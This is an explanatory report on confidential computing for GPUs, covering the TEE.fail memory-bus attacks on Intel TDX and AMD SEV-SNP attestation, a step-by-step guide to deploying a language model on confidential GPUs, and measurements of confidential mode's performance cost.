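A confidential GPU can be no more secure than the virtual machine that controls it, because the virtual machine holds the scans before the GPU receives them and fully controls the GPU's configuration. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a dozen publications on flaws in AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. Fixing most such flaws requires a firmware or microcode update. In October 2025, three groups of results showed that physical access to a server's memory could defeat the protection even on a fully updated machine.

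The weakness is that current server CPUs from Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. Unlike the MGX design, they don't use a new number for each write, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without knowing the key, and can sometimes work out what they are.

Intel accepted deterministic encryption to protect more memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided it but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte. They add that the change also removed protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, however, says that TDX detects this. The two papers may be describing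 different attackers, one who works through software on the host and one who has physical access to the memory chips.

Separate groups of researchers developed the first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security, Fall To Physical Attacks* reports that between them the attacks broke Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. Both worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory, so newer servers might still have been safe.

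TEE.fail ruled out that possibility. The WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and published the results on 28 October 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the difference is important because DDR5 machines run Intel TDX and the latest version of AMD SEV-SNP, which provide the confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA's GPUs need.

On an Intel server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date and trustworthy, the researchers extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. With this key they could sign a false report for any machine. On AMD's Zen 5 processors they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. The AMD result is serious for the program's owner but narrower than the Intel one, because the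 keys belonged to the program and not to AMD's attestation system. Google's TPU 8tx relies on Zen 5 processors.

The equipment cost under $1,000. Earlier research had put the price of such an attack at about $170,000, and some companies that used TEEs had argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory. The researchers also needed considerable expertise and time, but others can repeat a published attack with less of both.

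### How a CPU attack undermined GPU attestation

A GPU's attestation report proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere and runs approved firmware. The customer relies on the CPU's report to know that this GPU belongs to the machine that will receive the data. TEE.fail exploits this reliance without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU or reading its memory. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD, and Intel*, writes that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chip makers, which is true in effect but could give the wrong impression about NVIDIA's hardware.

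Suppose a dishonest company offers to run the hospital's diagnostic model. It obtains a valid report from a real H100 in another building and combines it with a forged CPU report. The hospital checks both signatures, finds them correct, and sends the key to its scans. The scans arrive on an ordinary machine whose owner can read them.

Chuang and colleagues used this kind of deception against dstack, a software kit from Phala Network that helps developers run programs inside TDX. They presented an NVIDIA report from one computer as if it belonged to another. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

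The TEE.fail researchers also broke the protections of BuilderNet, which handles transactions for Ethereum, and extracted the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises private contracts. Blockchain networks are the most exposed because many of them accept any machine with a valid attestation, whoever owns it and wherever it is. A large cloud company controls who enters its data centres, so an attacker would have to get inside, bribe an employee or already work for the company. The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research.

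### Do physical attacks count?

CyberInsider reports that the researchers notified Intel, AMD and NVIDIA between April and August 2025, before publishing, and that all three acknowledged the findings. Intel and AMD thanked the researchers by name. Neither disputed that the attack worked, but both said they don't promise protection against it.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that this kind of physical attack is out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) goes further and says that AMD plans no mitigations.

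The chip makers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. The exclusion predates the attack, since AMD's bulletin refers to a 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. They designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides guards, locked racks and cameras. Defending against someone with tools and plenty of time at the machine would also take extra circuitry and memory bandwidth, which every customer would pay for. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* itself describes the promise of TEEs as protection from attackers who control all of a system's software, which is different from having physical access to the hardware.

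The researchers reply that many customers use a TEE so that they don't have to trust the company that holds the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) similarly describes the appeal of a TEE as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it, and both from the customer who controls the data. If the operator can defeat the TEE by opening the server, the customer still has to trust the operator. Goodin puts much of the blame on the companies that build services on TEEs, whose promises he calls exaggerated.

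The chip makers' technical documents have been consistent, and a customer who read them carefully would not have expected protection from TEE.fail. But few hospitals read technical papers on SEV-SNP, and "the cloud company cannot see your data" is a stronger claim than those papers support. It would be more accurate to say that the company cannot see the data through its software.

NVIDIA's stated goal for the H100 goes beyond what the CPU makers promise. According to Nertney's 2023 account, confidential mode is meant to protect the customer's data and code even from a device that taps the CPU's memory. The IBM and Ohio State researchers also assume that an attacker may have physical access to the host and reach its memory. But NVIDIA relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt that memory, and both exclude this attack from their threat models. A buyer who combines the two products therefore gets the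 weaker of the two promises, and has to compare the two companies' documents to find this out.

Confidential computing still helps the hospital a great deal against a careless administrator, a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor, or another customer on the same server. Memory encryption should also still stop a thief who removes the memory chips and tries to read them elsewhere. But if the hospital fears the cloud company itself, or a government that could compel the company to act, attestation is much weaker evidence than it seemed before October 2025.

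### What has changed since

Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in its current CPUs with a microcode update, so a full fix would need new hardware. Intel's notice lists the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. AMD had not revised its bulletin by April 2026.

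Software can reduce the risk in the meantime. The researchers recommend that programs avoid writing secrets to memory in recognisable patterns, but The Hacker News notes that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. Each application would need its own changes, and these changes alone would not protect the CPU maker's attestation key.

The clearest change has come from the people who use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues report that, after their disclosure, operators began to add checks on a machine's location, so that customers can confirm the hardware is in a known cloud company's data centre before trusting its attestation. A stricter version accepts only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place. Several blockchain projects are introducing both checks.

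These checks are sensible, and they would have stopped the dishonest company in the example from using a forged report from its own premises. They also bring back some of the trust that TEEs were supposed to remove, because the customer now relies on the cloud company to keep attackers away from its servers. The researchers accept this. Their advice to users is to make sure that they trust their cloud. (The next section covers the precautions a customer can take when running a language model.)

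### Who pays for the testing

The equipment for this kind of research can be cheap, but skilled researchers are expensive. IBM presumably paid its six researchers, and public money supported the two at Ohio State. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation, is another source of funds. Its *$91,000 in Grants* (2026) announced in July that two university projects would receive $45,500 each. The Consortium chose them from 35 proposals submitted by 32 organisations.

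One grant went to David Oswald and Qifan Wang at Durham University, who also wrote the 2024 survey of confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. They are studying whether a confidential GPU that serves a language model leaks information about what users type. A language model keeps its intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. The way the machine manages this cache could affect its timing and power use. A hostile cloud company might be able to use these to learn how long a prompt is, where one request ends and the next begins, or even something about the content.

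The IBM and Ohio State team showed that timing reveals the approximate size of some transfers, but did not connect this to anything a customer would want to hide. The Durham researchers are trying to make that connection for prompts. If they succeed, the leak will be much harder to dismiss.

The other grant went to Chenghong Wang at Indiana University for Deko, a system that lets people verify how someone processed a dataset and which privacy rules they applied. This addresses the hospital's worry that the agreed program might itself misuse the scans.

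The winners can spend the money however they like, and the Consortium plans to publish summaries of their results and invite new proposals. But $45,500 probably covers less than a year of one researcher's time, and the study of the H100 had eight authors. The Consortium also doesn't mention access to NVIDIA's firmware or internal documents in its announcement. Without that access, the Durham team will have to start much as the IBM and Ohio State team did, by inferring from the outside how a closed system works.

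## Running a language model on confidential GPUs, step by step

Suppose the model company in the hospital example now sells a language model that summarises patients' notes. It runs the model on a cloud company's confidential GPUs, and the hospital sends it notes over the internet. The model company wants to hide its weights from the cloud company, and the hospital wants to hide its notes from both companies.

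No single document covers the whole deployment. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) describes how to release a model's decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. It is report IR 8320E from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written by two NIST staff and an Intel employee. NIST published it as a draft in May 2026 and took comments until 13 July, and no final version appears to have followed. The model in its worked example predicts diabetes risk from eight numbers, such as age and blood glucose. It is small enough to run on a CPU, so the draft has no GPU step.

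NVIDIA's reference architecture is the fullest guidance for GPUs. It was first generally released in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. The architecture combines NVIDIA's software with open-source tools and runs on Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing programs across many machines. NVIDIA also describes a version that uses ordinary confidential virtual machines.

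RAND, an American research institute, covers the subject in its AI security guide, but *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* gives definitions and a product list without deployment steps. The list includes CPU technologies from AMD, Intel, IBM and Arm but no NVIDIA GPU. RAND also uses "attestation" to mean assurances about a model's performance or fairness. A hospital that needs a signed hardware report could receive a governance document instead if it asks a vendor for attestation in that sense.

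The deployment has twelve steps. For each one, the table gives the main choice, a common mistake, and the sign that something has gone wrong.

| Step | Choice | Usual failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the threat model | Whom to distrust, and with what access | Assuming that a TEE stops every attack | No error until an incident |
| 2. Choose CPU, GPU and hosting | One GPU or several; rented or on site | Firmware and driver versions that don't work together | The GPU disappears or the launch fails |
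| 3. Build the software image | What to leave out; who can rebuild it | Nobody registers the new image's fingerprint | Attestation fails on the image measurement |
| 4. Start the virtual machine and GPU | Containers or ordinary virtual machines | A missing confidential setting | The launch fails and the message names the setting |
| 5. Check certificates and revocation | Live or stored answers | The stored answers are out of date | No error; a revoked device passes |
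| 6. Compare reports with reference values | Which versions to accept | The policy accepts too much | No error; the model runs normally |
| 7. Tie the CPU and GPU reports together | How to link them | Separate checks accept reports from two machines | No error; both reports pass |
| 8. Release the weight key | Who runs the key broker | An attacker takes over the administrator's account | An unexplained policy change or key release in the audit log |
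| 9. Encrypt user traffic | Where to decrypt it | Decryption outside the TEE | The encryption key doesn't belong to an attested machine |
| 10. Restrict logs and debugging | What may leave the TEE | The program logs users' prompts | An invented patient's name, sent as a test, turns up in the logs |
| 11. Re-attest after updates | How often to check | Firmware changes before the reference values do | Attestation fails at the next restart |
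| 12. Revoke after a flaw | Who can stop key release | Running machines keep their keys | They continue to answer requests |

A check that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because everything appears to work, whereas an overly strict check stops the service and somebody notices. Negative tests can catch a loose check. The tester gives the system something it should refuse, such as a GPU report from another machine, and confirms that the system refuses it. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* includes such tests, along with a sample key and model that contain nothing sensitive.

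### Whom to distrust and what to rent

Anthropic distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider in a paper on confidential inference. The provider may rent machines to the model owner, who builds a service on them, or offer a finished service of its own. A finished service is easier to use, but the provider's software handles the prompts, so a data owner such as a hospital has to check that software too.

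NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control in a similar way. The model company decides which measurements to approve and when to release the key. The hospital decides who may use the service, where outputs go and how long anyone keeps logs. A key-release authority maintains the reference values and the audit records, and the platform operator supplies the host's firmware and hypervisor. In the example, the cloud company shouldn't also be the key-release authority, because the model company and the hospital want protection from it.

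This arrangement protects the weights better than it protects the notes. NVIDIA says its design can't stop a malicious software image supplied by the model company, so the hospital has to inspect the image, pay someone else to inspect it, or trust the model company.

The choice of hardware depends mainly on whether the model fits on one GPU. Azure's H100 confidential virtual machines each had a single GPU when they became generally available in September 2024, and Hande (2024) recommended them for small and medium-sized models in *General Availability*. For larger models, NVIDIA's reference architecture supports several B200s, or several H100s or H200s in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves the NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

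When a confidential virtual machine uses several GPUs, it has to take all the GPUs on the server, so a model that needs two would occupy all eight on an eight-GPU server. NVIDIA also doesn't support dividing one GPU among customers in confidential mode, or mixing confidential and ordinary GPUs on a server. Research and trial use is free, but production use needs a licence.

Before renting anything, the model company should check its firmware and driver versions against NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. A known fault in Hopper firmware 1.6.0 can make a GPU "fall off the bus" during start-up in Protected PCIe mode, meaning the server no longer detects it. Version 1.7.0 avoids the fault.

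### Building an image that others can check

A flaw in any program inside the confidential virtual machine could expose the notes, so the image should contain as little as possible. NVIDIA's version omits most of what comes with an ordinary Linux system and uses a small start-up program designed to limit the ways it can be attacked.

The hospital also needs to know what code the image's fingerprint represents. In NVIDIA's procedure, the model company signs the image, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires someone to register the fingerprint before the key broker releases a production key. The signature identifies who built the image, but not the source code that went into it.

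A reproducible build fills this gap. The hospital's auditor compiles the source code independently and should get the same fingerprint, much as the parties using Graphcore's ITX each compile the training script. Even a date stored in one file would change the fingerprint, so the model company has to remove such differences. NIST's draft relies on expected measurements but doesn't explain how to make a build reproducible.

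Settings from outside a well-built image can still make it insecure. The cloud company runs Kubernetes, which passes settings called environment variables to a program at startup. If one of these variables sets where the program sends its logs, the cloud company could change it to receive the logs. NVIDIA warns that these variables and any storage the host attaches remain untrusted. The model company can protect a setting by delivering it as a sealed secret, which the program receives only after attestation.

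Finally, the model company encrypts the weights and uploads them. It keeps the key in its own key management system.

### Starting and checking the machine

The cloud company now switches the GPU to confidential mode and starts the virtual machine. In the Kubernetes version, an open-source tool called Kata Containers runs each group of programs in its own small virtual machine, so the model company doesn't have to rewrite them. If a setting is missing, the launch should fail with a message that identifies it, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*.

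NIST's example checks the virtual machine's start-up log for a line confirming that Intel TDX is active. This helps an engineer spot a mistake, but it proves nothing to the hospital because a dishonest host could produce the same line on an unprotected machine. The hospital and the model company need attestation, which works as follows in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*:

1. The verifier sends a new random number, called a nonce.
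2. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, along with measurements of the image. All of it includes the nonce.
3. The verifier checks the certificates, any revocations and the measurements. It rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features or an unapproved GPU state.
4. The key broker confirms who is asking for the key and whether the evidence passed.

To check whether a GPU has been revoked, the verifier can ask NVIDIA each time or use stored answers. Storing answers keeps the service running if it cannot reach NVIDIA, but a GPU may still pass hours after NVIDIA revokes it. NVIDIA's licence terms require customers to publish how often they store the output of its confidential-computing services, and to state that NVIDIA may update that output more often. The hospital should ask for this interval, since it limits how long a revoked GPU can go unnoticed.

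The nonce stops anyone from reusing an old report, but it doesn't tie the CPU and GPU reports to one computer. A dishonest operator could still forward the nonce to another machine and use that machine's GPU report, as in TEE.fail.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) links the two reports more closely. University researchers in Canada, Finland and Sweden designed it to prove facts about a model, such as which data trained it. Its software puts the GPU's attestation result into the data that the CPU signs, so nobody can later substitute another GPU's result without invalidating the signature. The researchers tested the protocol's logic with a formal verification tool. The link is still only as trustworthy as the CPU's signing key, and the design does not cover physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

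Choosing the reference values takes the most care, and NIST's draft sets a poor example. Bartock and colleagues write that a policy may require an approved model version, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware, but their sample policy requires only Intel TDX. It contains no fingerprint of the program, and it sets the option that enforces up-to-date firmware to "false", although the accompanying text requires the machine to be current.

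As written, the policy would apparently release the key to a TDX machine that had known flaws or ran different software. The example would still decrypt the model and print a prediction, so someone who copied the policy would see no sign of a problem. A policy for real weights should list the approved fingerprints and set a minimum firmware version for both chips.

### Releasing the key to the weights

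Once the machine passes, the key broker has to send the weight key in a form that no other machine can read. NIST's example does this in five steps:

1. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and has the public key included in its attestation result.
2. The key broker compares the attestation result with its release policy.
3. The broker asks the key management system for the weight key. This system applies a policy of its own.
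4. The broker encrypts the weight key with a temporary key, then encrypts the temporary key with the virtual machine's public key.
5. The virtual machine reverses both layers of encryption and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Someone who intercepts the message cannot use it without the private key. If the key management system applies a stricter second policy, a mistake in the broker's policy will not release the weights.

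An attacker who takes over the broker's administrator account could loosen the policy, and NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against this. The model company should therefore run the broker outside the cloud company's control and require more than one person to approve a change.

NIST's demonstration is much less careful. Its sample settings put the broker on the same machine as the model, give the model's program the broker's administrator password, and turn off the certificate check on the connection between them. Bartock and colleagues warn against keeping secrets in an unencrypted file and explain that an administrator would normally complete the setup before uploading the model. The demonstration is useful for learning the sequence of steps but not as a template.

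NVIDIA's instructions are safer but incomplete. NVIDIA's *Attestation* shows how to install a test copy of Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker. The test client has no TEE, so the correct result is the message "Access denied by policy", which confirms that Trustee refuses requests by default. NVIDIA leaves the production setup to the open-source project's documentation, so the model company has to combine guidance from at least two sources for the step that protects its most valuable asset.

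### Getting the notes into the TEE

The weights are now inside the TEE, but the notes still have to cross the cloud company's network. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves each application to secure its own connections.

Many web services decrypt traffic at a load balancer, which shares requests among several machines. If the load balancer is outside the TEE, the cloud company can read the notes. The hospital's software should instead encrypt each note so that only an attested machine can decrypt it.

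*Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* describes a service of this kind that Microsoft built for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The user's software encrypts a recording and sends it through relays to a gateway inside a confidential virtual machine, where it can be read. The relays can identify the user but cannot read the recording, and they reveal only their own identity to the gateway. This arrangement is called Oblivious HTTP.

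The gateway gets its private key only after Microsoft's attestation service has checked the virtual machine's software, including Whisper. The gateway then decrypts the recording, passes it to Whisper and encrypts the transcript before it is sent back.

OpenAI helped to test confidential inference on Azure, in a trial that ran Whisper on NVIDIA GPUs. In Hande's announcement, Matthew Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, wrote that the company was pleased to have worked with Azure on the test, but he gave no results. Neither company appears to have published how many recordings they processed, how fast the service ran, whether they found any flaws, or whether OpenAI later used the service for its own customers. Hande includes a chart of speeds for various models but doesn't connect it with OpenAI's test.

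Microsoft still offered the service only as a preview in 2026, according to slides by Azure's chief technology officer (Russinovich 2026, *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*). The slides list most of Azure's other confidential services as generally available. The long preview may reflect weak demand or other priorities as much as technical trouble. OpenAI's test is good evidence that a leading developer was interested in confidential GPUs in 2024, but not that it adopted them. Whisper is also much smaller than leading language models, so the test would reveal little about running such models across several GPUs.

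The model company Cohere sells a language model service with a similar aim. Its *Security Model* describes protecting prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying machines.

### Logs and debugging

The TEE doesn't stop a program from writing a patient's note into its error log. NVIDIA's configuration template reduces this risk by limiting what leaves the machine. The virtual machine can contact the key broker, the store of software images and NVIDIA's attestation services, but not the wider internet. The key broker's logs contain no user data, and the machine keeps its temporary files in memory.

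The model company still has to write its own program so that it doesn't log prompts. An engineer diagnosing a fault may want to record everything for a day, and this is when notes are most likely to leak. The safest course is to reproduce the fault with invented notes on a separate machine.

Administrators normally have other ways to look inside a running program. For example, the Kubernetes command kubectl exec runs instructions inside a container, but NVIDIA's reference architecture includes a fixed policy that blocks such commands from the host. NVIDIA also notes that developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which records how a program uses the GPU, don't work in confidential mode.

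Engineers who need these tools can switch the GPU to developer mode. The attestation report shows when this mode is on, and the release policy should reject any report that shows it. Otherwise, a machine left in developer mode after a test could receive the real weights.

### Updates and revocation

An attestation report describes the machine only at the time of the report. NVIDIA recommended regular attestation in its release notes for the H100. In that release, the virtual machine also had to restart after encrypting as much data as the encryption standard allows, and each restart requires another request for the weight key.

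If the cloud company installs new firmware before anyone registers the matching reference values, the running service may continue normally and then fail attestation at its next restart, possibly weeks later, when nobody connects the failure with the update. The key-release authority should first add the new values, then update and re-attest the machines, and finally delete the old values. If the old values remain, a hostile host could return to firmware with a known flaw and still pass attestation.

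Updating one server before the others is sensible because going back may be impossible. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading Hopper firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

When researchers find a serious flaw, the key-release authority first has to stop releasing keys. NVIDIA's list of procedures includes an emergency way to do this, but machines that already have the weight key can continue running. The model company has to shut them down, wait for a fix, and update the reference values. It should also encrypt the weights with a new key, in case an attacker obtained the old one. These steps don't help if someone has already copied the decrypted weights.

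Bartock and colleagues say the party releasing the key should set policies, including one for revocation. Their example ends when the program clears the decrypted model from memory, so it doesn't show how to revoke a key or a device.

### Who should run the verifier

The verifier decides whether a machine deserves the key, so it matters who controls it.

| Who runs it | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
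|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service; Intel Trust Authority in NIST's example | The customer already has to trust the maker's chip and keys | An outage or mistake can affect many customers at once |
| Cloud company | Microsoft's attestation service for Whisper | Closely connected to the cloud company's other services | The cloud company judges its own machines |
| Independent party | Trustee, run by the model company, the hospital or a contractor | Can reject firmware that the maker still approves | Needs skilled staff and still depends on the makers |

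The independent option still depends on NVIDIA. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains that the company's version of Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which maintains the reference values and validates the evidence. NVIDIA's open-source verifier also relies on NVIDIA's services, and because it runs inside the confidential virtual machine, the hospital would have to trust the virtual machine to check itself.

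An independent verifier is still the best choice when the hospital and the model company distrust the cloud company, because it lets them decide which software, firmware and machines to accept. It cannot remove their reliance on NVIDIA, but they depend on NVIDIA for the GPU's root of trust anyway. A small hospital probably cannot run its own verifier, so it might share one with other hospitals. A cloud company's verifier is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears outside hackers.

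### What remains exposed

A deployment can pass every check and still leak notes through an ordinary programming mistake. If the program confuses two users' sessions, it may send one patient's summary to another patient's doctor. NVIDIA's protection does not cover application flaws, and the company recommends the usual precautions, such as checking inputs.

The model's answers may also repeat parts of confidential records it learned from, and a customer can collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model. Bartock and colleagues write that encrypting a model also protects the data it processes from "indirect exposure". This is true if a thief steals the encrypted file, but a user with permission to ask questions may still get data from the answers, so the operator also has to limit queries and check outputs.

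The cloud company can stop the service at any time by deleting the program or refusing to start it. NVIDIA recommends running copies on several machines. If the hospital fears a deliberate shutdown, it should run at least one copy with a different cloud company.

The guidance conflicts most clearly on physical access. RAND's page repeats a claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custody company, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". NVIDIA considers most physical attacks out of scope and advises customers to keep the machines in physically secure data centres. TEE.fail showed that NVIDIA is right, so RAND should correct or remove the claim. NIST's draft has no step for physical security.

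NVIDIA's advice is hard to reconcile with one of the uses it promotes, in which a model company installs its weights in a customer's data centre. The model company may distrust the customer, who owns the building and can open the server. It cannot use attestation to find out who has physical access to the server.

For an installation like this, the model company needs a contract that requires physical controls, such as locked racks, cameras, a record of everyone who opens a server, and a list of the processors that may receive the key. For a rented machine, it can add the location checks that some TEE operators introduced after TEE.fail. If the customer won't accept such controls, the model company should assume that a determined customer could eventually extract the weights, and it should keep its most valuable models elsewhere.

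## What confidential mode costs in speed and money

Confidential mode slows the movement of data into and out of a GPU but barely slows the arithmetic inside it. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a program exchanges data with the CPU or with other GPUs. In recent tests of language models, throughput (the amount of text a machine processes per second) fell by about 1% to 39%. It can fall further in programs that keep moving large amounts of data onto the GPU.

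### Where the delays come from

Encrypting data for the bounce buffer slows transfers between the CPU and the GPU. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured the effect for Phala, the developer of dstack. On a B300, a Blackwell GPU, confidential mode cut the transfer speed from 55 to 11 GB/s. On an H200, from the older Hopper generation, the speed fell from 55 to 10 GB/s, so the newer GPU hardly helped.

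Confidential mode can make a model slower to load. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 60 GB. NVIDIA reported a transfer speed of about 4 GB/s for early H100 systems in confidential mode. At that speed, the model loads in about 60 ÷ 4 = 15 seconds. At an assumed 50 GB/s without confidential mode, it loads in 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 seconds.

The extra 14 seconds per load matter little to a service that loads its model once a week, but they add up for one that keeps switching models. For *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped models in and out of a single H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, so confidential mode reduced it by 31–41%.

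Submitting work to the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai found that submitting one piece of work to a B200 took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode.

These delays add up because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one test, each step needed about 185 submissions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the usual 4.5. With eight requests running together, throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

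The fixed delay slows a larger batch proportionally less because a single step serves every request in it. If the arithmetic for a big batch took 20 milliseconds, the same 2.3 milliseconds would lengthen the step by about 12% instead of 50%. The delay is also a smaller share of a longer computation. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the penalty on the H200 shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

Arithmetic inside an H100 runs at normal speed because the data there is unencrypted, and newer GPUs behave the same way. Yin and Wang ran a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on the B300, which took 7.04 seconds in confidential mode and 7.03 seconds without it. But one of their memory tests ran 9% slower in confidential mode, and they don't explain why.

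They also disagree with Asad and Grunseid about the main cause of delay. In their tests, small copies from the CPU to the GPU accounted for almost all the lost time, and the time taken to start work on the GPU did not explain it. They estimate that setting up each copy takes about 330 microseconds, but some of their small copies finished in 30 to 40 microseconds, so not every copy can take that long to set up. The two teams used different GPUs, models and batch sizes, and each may be right about its own system.

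### What four teams measured

For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested a machine rented from Google Cloud. All three work at Mozilla. The table compares their results with those from Confidential.ai, ETH Zurich and NVIDIA.

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters); 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 1.5% on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |
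| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Qwen3-8B on unmodified serving software; 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B at 10 requests per second; Qwen3-30B-A3B at 5 | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 NVL with an AMD CPU, rented from Azure | Llama 2 7B; various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B; 4 to 256 requests at once, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in and 1,024 out | 1.0–7.5% |

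NVIDIA's headline figure for confidential mode is "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to the best case. NVIDIA's 14 published throughput results average about 96%, and the worst is 92.5%. NVIDIA also lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but leaves it out of its table.

The Mozilla losses in the table are smaller than the published drops of 17.7% and 21.1% because Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the confidential result, while the table divides it by the normal one. For Mistral-7B, throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a drop of 15.0% from normal.

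Their finding that users waited 22–28% longer for the first token also needs careful interpretation. The paper labels these times in seconds, which would mean an average wait of almost five minutes for Mistral-7B even without confidential mode. In a separate test, the machine never completed more than 1.54 Mistral requests per second, so sending 10 per second probably created a long queue. Most of the extra wait would then have come from the queue moving more slowly.

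That separate test is more useful for planning. It kept a fixed number of requests running by starting a new one whenever another finished. Qwen3-30B-A3B handled at most 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode, compared with 1.01 normally. With 32 requests running, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential machine had reached its limit. A modest loss of capacity can cause a very long wait when a service is busy.

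### Why the results differ

The widest gap comes from software. Serving programs normally copy the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for this copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. With Qwen3-8B on a single B200, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. A different model, whose design prevents this overlap even outside confidential mode, lost only 2–3%.

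The loss is also smaller for longer answers. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. The GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data over NVLink while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

Using several GPUs adds the overhead of encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the link's bandwidth by 11–18% and made small messages take about four times as long. The loss also depends on how the operator divides the model. Splitting each layer across GPUs creates more encrypted traffic than placing different parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs, because the GPUs have to combine their results after every layer.

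Confidential mode can cause a larger percentage slowdown on faster GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a workload that lost about 10% of its speed on an RTX Pro 6000 lost about 26% on the much faster B300. The B300 finished the arithmetic sooner, but the communication delays did not shrink to match. The comparison is not exact because the B300 also ran a newer version of the serving software.

NVIDIA has an obvious interest in reporting a low overhead, and it tuned the software before measuring, so its results show what specialists can achieve. The Mozilla results may be closer to what an ordinary customer gets, though Wang and colleagues don't name their serving software. Tuning can't fully explain the difference, because Chrapek and colleagues also rented an H100 and lost less than 8%.

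### Software that recovers the lost speed

Some of the early work came from universities. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), whose team included a researcher at Northeastern University, predicted which data the GPU would need next and encrypted it in advance. Without this technique, confidential mode on an H100 reduced throughput by up to 52.8% for a 30-billion-parameter model and 88.2% for a 66-billion-parameter one. The larger model takes up 132 GB at 16 bits, more than an H100 can hold, so parts of it probably had to cross the slow link repeatedly. PipeLLM kept the loss below 19.6%.

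More recent changes went into the open-source programs that many companies use to serve models. NVIDIA lists three:

- SGLang, a serving program, now uses a separate worker to copy tokens back to the CPU, so its scheduler no longer has to wait.
- SGLang can record more of its GPU operations as a "CUDA graph" and submit them together. This avoids paying the 12-microsecond delay for each one.
- FlashInfer, a library of GPU routines, uses a different clock to choose the fastest routine. Confidential mode restricts the usual timers because they could leak information, and the library had been making its choices from unreliable measurements.

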